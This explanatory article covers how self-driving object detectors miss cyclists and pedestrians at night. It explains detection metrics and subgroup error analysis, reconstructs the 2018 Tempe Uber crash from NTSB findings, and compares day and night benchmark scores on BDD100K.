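# Night and cyclist detection failures in self-driving perception, and how error analysis by subgroup exposes them

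## How road-user detection is scored and what an average hides

A self-driving car finds pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles with an object detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled examples to find road users in sensor data. The detector is one component of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Other components use its detections to predict where each road user will go and to decide when to steer or brake. Before a detector goes on the road, engineers run it on a test set of recorded scenes in which human annotators have marked the road users, and they summarise its errors in a few numbers.

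Those numbers are averages, so a detector that scores well can still miss many cyclists, many people at night and, most often of all, cyclists at night. Error analysis by subgroup computes the error rate separately for each of these groups in the test set. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 78 traffic datasets, cites the World Health Organization's figure of about 1.19 million road deaths a year. More than half of the dead are vulnerable road users, meaning people without a vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

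### What a detector receives and returns

Most designs use some combination of cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records the brightness and colour of light at each pixel. It gives the finest detail for telling a cyclist from a pedestrian, but it does not measure distance directly, and at night it depends on headlamps and street lighting.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which yields a three-dimensional cloud of points. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, but fewer points land on a person who is farther away. Radar does the same with radio waves and also uses the echo's shift in frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Darkness doesn't affect radar, but it resolves shape poorly.

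For each frame, the detector returns a list of boxes. In a camera image, a box is a rectangle defined by the position of one corner, a width and a height. With lidar, it is usually a cuboid in space. Each box has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The software that controls the car often acts only on boxes whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran YOLOX, a common camera detector, on film of a car ahead on a highway. At close range the scores stayed at 0.90 or above, but beyond about 70 metres they fluctuated and briefly fell as low as 0.24, even though the car never left the picture. With a threshold of 0.4, the car would drop in and out of the list of detected objects. A lower threshold keeps more real objects but also more false detections. Jiang and colleagues favour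 a lower threshold for emergency braking to protect vulnerable road users, because the consequences of missing a person are so serious.

### From boxes to a score

A predicted box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box is high enough. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. Suppose an annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high around a pedestrian, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right. The overlap is 3,000 square pixels and the combined area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6, and the box passes at the common threshold of 0.5. Small objects leave less room for error. If the person is far away and only 8 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 3 pixels lowers the IoU to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the box fails.

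A predicted box that matches an annotated object of the same class is a true positive. A predicted box with no match is a false positive, and an annotated object with no match is a false negative. Each annotated object can match only one prediction, so a second box on the same cyclist counts as a false positive. If the detector outlines a cyclist perfectly but labels the box "pedestrian", standard scoring records a false negative for cyclists and a false positive for pedestrians, even though a car might well brake for that box.

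Three ratios follow from the counts:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of the detector's boxes that are right.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of annotated objects that the detector finds.
- Miss rate = 1 − recall, the share it does not find.

All three depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence by averaging precision over all recall levels for one class, which gives the area under the precision-recall curve. In an invented example, a test set has four cyclists and the detector returns five "cyclist" boxes. In descending order of confidence, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The first two correct boxes bring recall to 25% and then 50%, both at a precision of 1, and the third brings it to 75% at a precision of 3/4. The detector never finds the fourth cyclist,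 so the last quarter of the recall axis adds nothing. AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over the classes. Many benchmarks (public test sets with a fixed scoring procedure) also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tight boxes as well as detections. Because mAP combines the effects of misses, false detections and loosely drawn boxes, an mAP of 0.60 does not mean that the detector finds 60% of road users. Recall and miss rate are easier to interpret when assessing which road users the detector misses.

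### Slices and the operational design domain

A slice is a subset of the evaluation data defined by a stated property, such as "night" or "cyclist". The literature uses "slice", "subgroup" and "subset" interchangeably, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They give each annotated object an error value of 0 if the model gets it right and 1 if it does not, based on a threshold for a measure such as IoU. A slice's error rate is the mean of these values over its objects. A slice is weak if its error rate is clearly higher than that of the whole test set.

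The stated property matters in this definition because an engineer would learn nothing new from a set made up of every object the detector missed, even though its error rate would be 100%. "Cyclists at night" is useful because it describes road users the car has yet to encounter, and because an engineer can use it to decide which data to collect next. It is an intersectional slice, meaning one that combines two or more properties.

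The properties worth slicing by depend on the car's operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and lighting in which its driving system is meant to work. A robotaxi service that runs around the clock needs a night slice, but a campus shuttle that runs only by day does not. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue for slicing along the dimensions of the ODD because safety experts already base their arguments on them.

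### An invented example with 10,000 road users

This example uses an invented detector and test set, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The test set holds 10,000 annotated road users.

| Group | In the test set | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians by day | 9,000 | 8,550 | 95% |
| Pedestrians at night | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Cyclists by day | 360 | 306 | 85% |
| Cyclists at night | 40 | 20 | 50% |
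| All road users | 10,000 | 9,356 | 93.6% |

Overall recall is 93.6%, close to the result for daytime pedestrians, because they make up nine in ten of the road users. Recall is 78.1% (500 of 640) at night and 81.5% (326 of 400) for cyclists. Both results are weak and deserve attention, but neither reveals that the detector misses half of cyclists at night, because 600 of the 640 road users at night are pedestrians and 360 of the 400 cyclists are riding in daytime.

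Estimating recall for cyclists at night from the neighbouring rows does not help much either. Darkness lowers pedestrian recall by 15 points, and daytime recall is 10 points lower for cyclists than for pedestrians. If these differences simply added up, recall for cyclists at night would be 70%.

The overall, night and cyclist recall figures are consistent with the detector finding any number of the 40 night cyclists, from none to all. If it found all 40, it would also need to find 460 night pedestrians and 286 daytime cyclists to produce the same 78.1% recall at night and 81.5% for cyclists. If it found none, it would need to find 500 and 326. (The number of daytime pedestrians found shifts by 20 in one direction or the other to keep the total at 9,356.) Recall on night cyclists therefore has to be measured separately.

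Developers who see only the average also have little reason to look for subgroup failures. If a software update made the detector miss every cyclist at night, overall recall would fall from 93.6% to 93.4%. An unrelated improvement that detected 20 more of the 9,000 daytime pedestrians would bring it back to 93.6%.

With only 40 night cyclists, the 50% would have a wide margin of error. A plain count also weights a miss in the car's path the same as a miss on the far pavement.

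### Why results tables show classes and leave out conditions

Benchmarks reveal gaps between classes almost automatically, because the detector outputs a class for each detection, the scoring procedure computes AP separately for each class, and mAP weights all classes equally, however rare they are. In the invented example, the plain mean of pedestrian recall and cyclist recall is 87.8%. The failed update would lower it to 85.3%, a drop of 2.5 points, while the overall figure moved by 0.2. With ten classes in the mean, the drop would shrink to half a point, but the cyclist row of the table would still show the full fall from 81.5% to 76.5%.

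Scoring software groups results by class but not by lighting, because a detector has to output the class of each object but not whether it is night. Day and night frames therefore go into the same calculation. A benchmark's documentation may list the lighting of every frame while its results table has only one column per class. Finding the average precision for cyclists at night requires selecting the night frames and rerunning the scoring for cyclists.

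The labels needed for such a selection often do not exist. Gannamaneni and colleagues report that image metadata matching an ODD are scarce because human annotation of large datasets is too slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues find that imbalanced distributions and inconsistent or insufficient annotations recur in datasets across the fields they survey. Some datasets are better labeled. BDD100K, a large public set of American driving videos, covers varied weather and lighting and has labels for the scene as a whole, so selecting its night slice takes little more than a filter.

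There are also too many possible intersections for a results table to include them all by default. Three classes, three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and three distance bands already make 108 slices, most of them nearly empty. Someone with some idea of what is dangerous has to choose which slices to report.

AP is also harder to compute and interpret on slices of the data. A false positive matches no annotated object, so it has no age or degree of occlusion, and there is no natural way to assign it to a slice based on such properties. It can be assigned to a lighting slice, because lighting applies to the whole frame. But if night frames contain fewer cyclists than day frames and just as many false positives per frame, precision will be lower at night even if the detector finds real cyclists equally well. Recall avoids both problems because it counts only annotated objects. It should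 still be reported with the rate of false positives, since a detector can raise recall simply by reporting more boxes.

The usual scores also average over distance. Jiang and colleagues criticise AP, IoU and related measures for judging each frame in isolation, and propose measuring the farthest distance at which detection stays reliable. They define detection as reliable when the product of IoU and confidence exceeds a chosen quality level with a chosen probability. They tested the measure on 1,231 images from a Virginia test track, showing a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian at 4 to 250 metres. The images cover clear daylight and three conditions with artificial rain: day, night, and night with street lighting. For one detector, Grounding DINO, the reliable distance to the sedan was substantially shorter in daytime rain than in clear daylight. Unlike AP, a distance in metres can be used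 directly in a braking calculation. But the images include no cyclists and no dry nights, so they cannot show how far away a detector can pick up a cyclist in ordinary darkness.

### How many deaths happen in the dark

Night cyclists make up 0.4% of the invented test set, but crash statistics suggest that their frequency is a poor guide to how much it matters if a detector handles them badly.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, keeps a census of fatal crashes. Its *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024, 76% of them in the dark, 20% in daylight and 2% each at dawn and dusk. Cyclist deaths were split more evenly between darkness and daylight. NHTSA's *Bicyclists and Other Cyclists* (2026) reports 1,103 deaths, 52% of them in the dark, 44% in daylight, 3% at dusk and 1% at dawn. Both sets of percentages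 exclude cases with unknown lighting.

Together, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the pedestrians and cyclists killed on US roads in 2024 died in the dark. About 570 cyclists died in the dark, or 7% of all pedestrian and cyclist deaths that year.

The 2024 figures are the latest federal ones. GHSA (2026), the association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, a fall of 7%. The share of deaths in the dark was also high in earlier records, at 76.3% for pedestrians in the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's summary of federal records that end in 2023. The National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) reports that pedestrian deaths in darkness rose by 63% between 2010 and 2020, from 3,030 to 4,951, while deaths in daylight or other light rose by 21%.

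Michigan Traffic Crash Facts reports that 1,790 cyclists were involved in crashes of any severity with motor vehicles in 2024. Of these, 1,420 were riding in daylight and 294 in the dark, 204 of them on lit roads and 90 on unlit ones. Darkness therefore accounted for 16% of the cyclists in these crashes, compared with 52% of cyclist deaths nationwide. One state's crashes are not strictly comparable with national deaths, but the gap is large enough to suggest that crashes in the dark are much more often fatal. A test set that mirrored ordinary cycling, or even ordinary cycling crashes, would contain few of the situations in which cyclists die.

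The European figures are less direct. Slootmans (2023), in *Facts and Figures Pedestrians*, counts 3,608 pedestrian deaths in the European Union in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic, and sorts them by hour, weekday and month but not by light. Up to twice as many pedestrians died in the winter months as in the months from March to June. Long nights would produce this pattern, but so could bad weather or a change in how much people walk, and Slootmans notes that most EU countries lack complete data on walking. The European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* gives a more recent total of about 19,400 road deaths of all kinds, but does not show how many happened in the dark.

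These figures show where an undetected person is most likely to die, which is reason enough to measure recall there separately, but they don't measure how hard it is to see a person at night. In 43% of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US in 2024, the driver, the pedestrian or both had drunk alcohol, though it may not have contributed to the crash. Hit-and-run drivers struck 24% of the pedestrians who died that year. Almost all the drivers were human, and a car with lidar may fail in different places.

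Comparing crash figures with detector scores requires care because their road-user categories may differ. Since 2022, NHTSA has counted riders of motorised bicycles as cyclists, having previously grouped them with motorcyclists. In the European statistics, a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian.

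## The Tempe collision of 2018: a person with a bicycle at night

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting.

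The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data the ADS had recorded. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified Herzberg, and where it expected her to go, at each point in the last few seconds before impact. Readers can use this record to tell which parts of the system failed and when.

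Night driving was part of the system's operational design domain (ODD). Uber limited testing in Tempe to 45 mph, kept it off highways and ruled out heavy rain and snow, but did not restrict lighting conditions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, lists daytime, night-time and twilight among the permitted conditions. Uber also trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they encountered such people on test drives.

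### The last 5.6 seconds

The SUV was travelling north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second. Herzberg was walking from the central median, on the SUV's left, towards the right-hand side of the road. The table is based on the NTSB's reconstruction, and each entry applies until the next one.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
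| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision path |

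At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass Herzberg on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software first registered an emergency. The SUV had begun to slow slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

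### Detection and classification

Radar detected the woman with the bicycle when the SUV was about 107 metres away, and lidar did so 0.4 seconds later. The ADS then tracked her until the crash, so detection worked in the sense of finding that there was an object on the road. A common account of the crash is nevertheless that the car did not see her. The Transport Topics headline *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* gives roughly that account, although the article reports that the sensors detected her.

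The claim is closer to the truth for the cameras. Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact in the video from the ADS's forward camera and a separate dashboard camera. The dashboard recording shows her shoes first, then the bicycle's wheel rims. She was wearing a dark coat, and the wheels had no side reflectors.

NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the dashboard video suggests. Four days after the crash, police placed an officer with a bicycle near the median, and a colleague driving the SUV could see her from 194 metres. The distance would probably be shorter in ordinary driving, because the colleague was moving at 5 mph and looking for someone.

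The software labelled Herzberg a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian. (Smart Cities Dive, a news site, includes "pedestrian" among the labels, but the recorded data contradict this.) *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the preliminary findings, notes that distant objects are commonly labelled "unknown" when first detected. But the software labelled Herzberg "unknown" again 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was less than 30 metres from the SUV.

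Accounts differ on why the software never classified the person as a pedestrian. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. One passage in the NTSB report supports this by linking the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. But the report's analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians and did not assume they might cross away from a crosswalk. If the first account is right, better recognition would not have helped, because a rule excluded the correct label. Under the second, the system may have simply failed to recognize a person partly hidden behind a bicycle frame.

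It is also unclear how much the darkness contributed. The software combined data from all three kinds of sensor, yet NTSB's table attributes every label to radar or lidar. The camera, the sensor best suited to telling a pedestrian from a cyclist, showed little of Herzberg until she was about 40 metres away. In daylight, it might have helped the software classify her correctly sooner. NTSB did not test this or publish separate error rates for day and night, so the crash does not establish that this detector was worse in the dark.

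### Tracking and prediction

A wrong label need not cause a fatal crash if the car still predicts where the object is going. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its class and location. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane.

When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. Each time it switched Herzberg's class between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", it therefore discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road.

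Because objects classed as "other" were unidentified, the software assigned them no goal and treated their current locations as static. It treated such an object as a possible obstacle only if that location was directly in the SUV's path. The software classified Herzberg as "other" several times while she was still one lane away.

The woman's positions alone were enough to predict the crossing. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB report, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, when she entered the left through lane. If she continued in a straight line at the same speed, she would be about 13 metres from the kerb at impact. The SUV's lane ran from roughly 10 to 14 metres from the kerb. This is a rough calculation from rounded distances, but it doesn't require knowing whether she was a pedestrian or a cyclist.

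Lost history was only part of the problem. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software had a full second to record positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Its assumption that bicycles follow lanes evidently outweighed the sideways movement in the data. A continuous "pedestrian" label might have worked better, because the software assigned no fixed goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks and could predict a crossing from their observed velocity.

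### Braking

The late prediction mattered because the ADS had strict limits on how hard it could brake. It could decelerate at no more than 7 m/s², and its deceleration could change no faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit), so the brakes took at least 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force.

The SUV needs about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph. During the first 1.4 seconds, its deceleration rises at 5 m/s³ to 7 m/s², so it loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s of speed and covers 19.7 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6, or about 25 metres. It then brakes from 14.8 m/s at a constant 7 m/s², which takes another 14.8²/(2 × 7), or about 16 metres.

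Multiplying speed by the time left puts the SUV about 51 metres from the point of impact at 2.6 seconds and 23 metres at 1.2 seconds. (Both figures are a metre or so too high because the SUV was slowing.) When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, it could therefore still have stopped the SUV within its own limits, with about half a second to spare. By 2 seconds before impact it no longer could, and it recognised the danger only at 1.2 seconds.

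The system then held off braking for one second, during which the SUV covered about 19 of the remaining 23 metres. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, for any emergency that required braking beyond the limits. During the pause, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert her when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the pause because false alarms could otherwise cause unnecessary and extreme manoeuvres.

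After the pause, the ADS was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the impact less severe, the ADS instead sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Within the system's limits, braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed only to about 34 mph, because the SUV would have reached Herzberg before the brakes reached full permitted force. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. The SUV itself could brake harder still. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres if the brakes acted instantly. Real brakes need a fraction of a second to build up force, so the SUV probably could not quite have stopped in time.

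The car did not necessarily have to stop to avoid the collision, since slowing down would have given Herzberg time to walk clear. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when a collision is imminent, might have slowed it enough. Uber switched AEB off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with AEB active. AEB braked 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it cannot show how reliably AEB would have recognised her in the dark. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided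 the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### Supervision and the probable cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show on it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

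The Board also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators poorly and failing to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Its vehicles had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

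The NTSB's statement of probable cause emphasizes the operator and does not mention the perception errors, but this doesn't mean that the perception software performed acceptably. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make mistakes and asked whether Uber had enough safeguards to contain them. In separate findings, it said that Uber failed to manage the risk from the system's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

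### Changes to the software

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The revised software kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it included crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's AEB could stay on, and put a second operator back in the vehicle.

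At NTSB's request, Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the Tempe crash. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. If the test replayed the recorded sensor data, as NTSB describes, those data were good enough to recognise her in the dark. The result is weak evidence about night performance in general, since Uber ran the test itself on a single case that its engineers already knew. The new version included multiple changes, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one of them.

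### Scoring class and path over time

A recall score that ignored class would have counted Herzberg as detected from 107 metres onwards. Standard scoring by class would have counted her as a missed pedestrian in every frame if the annotators had labelled her as a pedestrian. If they had labelled people pushing bicycles as cyclists, the frames in which the software classified her as a "bicycle" would have counted as correct, including the full second in which it predicted the wrong path.

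Scores for individual frames also do not measure class instability, which appears only across frames. Suppose two detectors each label a person correctly in eight of ten frames, so both score 80%. The first is wrong in frames 1 and 2, after which the tracker can build up eight frames of history. The second is wrong in frames 4 and 7, so its label changes four times, and under Uber's rule the tracker would never have more than three frames of history. Counting class changes per person, or measuring the longest period with a stable class, would distinguish the two detectors.

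The predicted path needs its own score, because a stable label did not produce a correct prediction in Tempe. The simplest method is to compare a person's predicted position two or three seconds ahead with their actual position at that time. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay in the left lane. She was in the next lane when the SUV arrived, so the prediction was wrong by roughly a lane's width, or 4 metres. Scoring both labels and predicted paths on a slice of "people with bicycles" would have exposed the fault if the slice contained enough people crossing the road.

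Uber would have had to assemble such a slice deliberately. Its fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, but few people walked or cycled there. A one-day count near the site in June 2018 recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, and a nearby musical event had probably raised the numbers. The fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode gave no warning either. Another vehicle had hit the test vehicle in 33 of them, and the test vehicle had not struck a pedestrian or cyclist in any.

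One crash cannot show how often the software lost track of people with bicycles, or whether it did so more often at night. Answering those questions would have required data on crossings with and without a bicycle, by day and in the dark, to separate the effect of the bicycle from that of the light.

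## Day against night: the same detectors on public driving data

With public driving datasets, engineers can run one detector on labelled day and night images and compare its scores, which the Tempe crash did not allow. Detectors trained only on daytime images lose accuracy at night in every such test described here, but the size of the loss varies greatly. It depends on the training data, the content of the night images, and the darkness itself.

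### Why a camera records less at night

A camera pixel measures brightness by counting the photons that reach it during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N from frame to frame. Engineers call this variation shot noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N, so it falls from 100 to 10 when the average count falls from 10,000 photons to 100.

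If a pixel on the road collects 10,000 photons by day and a pixel on a dark coat collects 8,000, the difference is 2,000. The noise in that difference is √18,000, or about 134, so the difference is 15 times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 80. The coat is still 20% darker than the road, but the difference of 20 photons is only 1.5 times the noise. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels would cut the noise to a tenth. That works for a person's torso, but it blurs away a bicycle frame two pixels wide.

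The camera's electronics add read noise, which matters most when there is little light. If the read noise is equivalent to 5 photons, a pixel that collects 10 photons has a total noise of √(10 + 25), or 5.9, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.7. Raising the camera's sensitivity (ISO) brightens the image but amplifies the shot noise along with the signal, and software that brightens the image afterwards has the same limitation. In a review of earlier work, Lin, Parsi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions*, report that most such software produces pleasing pictures without improving detection.

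A longer exposure collects more photons, but road users move while the shutter is open. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s travels 15 cm in 30 milliseconds. At a distance of 20 metres, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records that movement as a blur of 0.15 × 1,000/20 = 7.5 pixels. A frame tube 4 cm thick is only 2 pixels wide at that distance, so the blur is almost four times as wide as the tube. Making the exposure four times as long doubles the signal-to-noise ratio but also quadruples the blur.

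On an unlit road, most of the light on a pedestrian or cyclist comes from the car's own headlamps. Lin and colleagues put the effective range at about 50 metres for low beams and 150 metres for high beams, and note that a pedestrian in black clothing may not be visible until 10 metres away. The headlamp light reaching a person falls with the square of the distance. Someone 40 metres away receives a quarter of the light they would at 20 metres, which halves the signal-to-noise ratio of each pixel. They also cover a quarter as many pixels. The Uber SUV needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph within its software's braking limits. If its camera had first detected a person at the 50-metre range of low beams, the SUV would have had to start braking in less than half a second to stop in time.

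Bright lights cause a different problem, because each pixel can record only a limited amount of light before it saturates. A pixel's dynamic range is the ratio of that limit to the faintest signal it can distinguish from noise. Suppose a pixel saturates at 10,000 photons, and an oncoming headlamp is 10,000 times as bright as a dark coat. In an exposure where a pixel receives 80 photons from the coat, a pixel imaging the headlamp would receive 800,000, so the lamp would appear as a white patch. An exposure short enough to show the lamp properly would leave the coat too dark to see. Some cameras combine a short exposure with a long one, but a moving cyclist may be in a different place in each.

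Some of the headlamp's light also scatters inside the lens and spreads over the surrounding pixels as flare. If flare adds 900 photons to each pixel on the coat and the road, the difference between them is still 20 photons, but the noise in that difference rises from 13 to about 44, so the coat can no longer be distinguished from the road.

### Night images in public datasets

BDD100K, an American driving dataset, labels its images by time of day. Lin and colleagues count 79,828 labelled images, of which 31,900 (40%) show night and another 7% show dusk or dawn. According to figures they cite, only about a quarter of travel takes place at night, so BDD100K over-represents night driving.

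Many other datasets have little or no night data. Less than 2% of the images in COCO, a general photo collection used to pretrain many detectors, were taken in low light. KITTI and Cityscapes, both standard driving datasets, have no annotated low-light images. A developer who relied on those two could not train a detector for night driving or discover that it fails at night.

NightOwls, one of a few datasets that specialise in night, consists of colour images of pedestrians. Lin and colleagues report that when its creators compared leading pedestrian detectors in the late 2010s, none performed well, even those trained on night images. Another dataset, KAIST, pairs colour and thermal images from both day and night. In *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection*, Bouzoulas, Alamikkotervo and Ojala (2025) used about 76,000 of these pairs, 31% of them from low-light conditions. They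 left out images labelled with cyclists, partly because there were too few to train on.

### Day and night scores

The cleanest recent comparison on BDD100K comes from Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*. They drew 27,971 day images and 27,971 night images and kept a tenth of each set for validation. They trained one detector on the day set, one on the night set and a third on both, then tested all three on 3,929 unseen day images and 3,929 unseen night images. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for YOLOv7, a common camera detector.

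| Training images | Day test | Night test |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 60.1% | 49.5% |
| Night only | 49.2% | 54.4% |
| Day and night | 59.7% | 56.5% |

The day-trained detector scores 10.6 points lower at night than by day. Training on both day and night images reduces the gap to 3.2 points and barely lowers the daytime score. The result holds for other networks in the same study, which scored 0.6 to 3.7 points lower at night than by day when trained on both sets.

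Detectors trained only in clear daylight have improved, but they still do worse at night. *GIFT* (2026) reports the best results so far on a benchmark, built mostly from BDD100K, that tests whether a detector trained in one condition works in others. Its strongest detector scores 76% in clear daylight and 63.3% on clear nights, a drop of 12.7 points. At night, its average precision is 72.6% for people and 59.3% for bicycles. These scores cover seven classes, so they are not directly comparable with those of Pavlitska and colleagues.

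*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) reports a much larger gap. A detector trained on BDD100K's day images scored 71.1% by day and 7.3% at night. Another, trained on both day and night images, scored 69.4% by day and 44.5% at night. Darkness alone cannot explain the 7.3% score, because day-trained detectors in the other BDD100K studies kept most of their accuracy on the dataset's night images. Something in the choice of network, images or training must have made this detector unusually fragile. Developers therefore have to measure the night penalty for their own detector instead of relying on a typical figure from the literature.

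The best colour-camera detector that Bouzoulas and colleagues tested on KAIST found 36.9% of pedestrians in low light, with a precision of 72.2%. They concluded that none of their colour detectors was reliable enough to use alone. They did not test those detectors by day, so we can't tell from their results how much worse the detectors do at night.

A gap in mAP may also understate how much recall drops at night in a car that uses a fixed confidence threshold, because poor images tend to lower the detector's confidence in real objects. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, degraded photographs with noise, blur and other artificial effects and measured how the best threshold shifted, meaning the one that best balances precision and recall (the highest F1 score). For one person detector, it was about 0.27 on clean images and about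 0.05 on heavily pixelated ones. Choosing a threshold for each image instead of keeping the clean-image threshold raised average F1 from 64.1% to 66.0%. The gain is small and the images were not real night scenes, but a night test should still include recall at the threshold the car will use.

### Missing data and missing signal

If a detector does badly at night because it was trained on few night images, its developers can collect more, but if the camera did not record enough of the person, they need better lighting, another sensor or a lower speed. We can roughly separate these causes using the results from Pavlitska and colleagues, because their day and night training sets are equally large.

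For YOLOv7, the day-trained detector scores 60.1% by day and 49.5% at night. Replacing its training images with the same number of night images raises the night score to 54.4%. The gap of 10.6 points therefore splits into two parts:

- 54.4 − 49.5 = 4.9 points come from training on the wrong lighting.
- 60.1 − 54.4 = 5.7 points remain when each detector trains and runs in its own lighting.

By this measure, unsuitable training data account for just under half of the gap. The same calculation for five other networks in the study gives shares from 33% to 71%. The two smallest networks have the highest shares, which suggests that larger networks transfer more of what they learn from daytime data to night.

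The remaining 5.7 points reflect differences between the day and night test scenes as well as missing signal. Adding the day images to the night training set shrank this gap, raising YOLOv7's night score by another 2.1 points to 56.5%. The combined set is twice as large, however, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of daytime images from the effect of having more images.

Lin and colleagues used about 32,000 BDD100K images each time and varied only the mix of day and night. They kept class proportions roughly constant so that changing the lighting would not also change the number of bicycles or buses. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for YOLOv5s, a small camera detector.

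| Day images in training | Night images in training | Day test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 72.4% | 43.6% |
| 70% | 30% | 61.5% | 53.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 65.9% | 65.7% |
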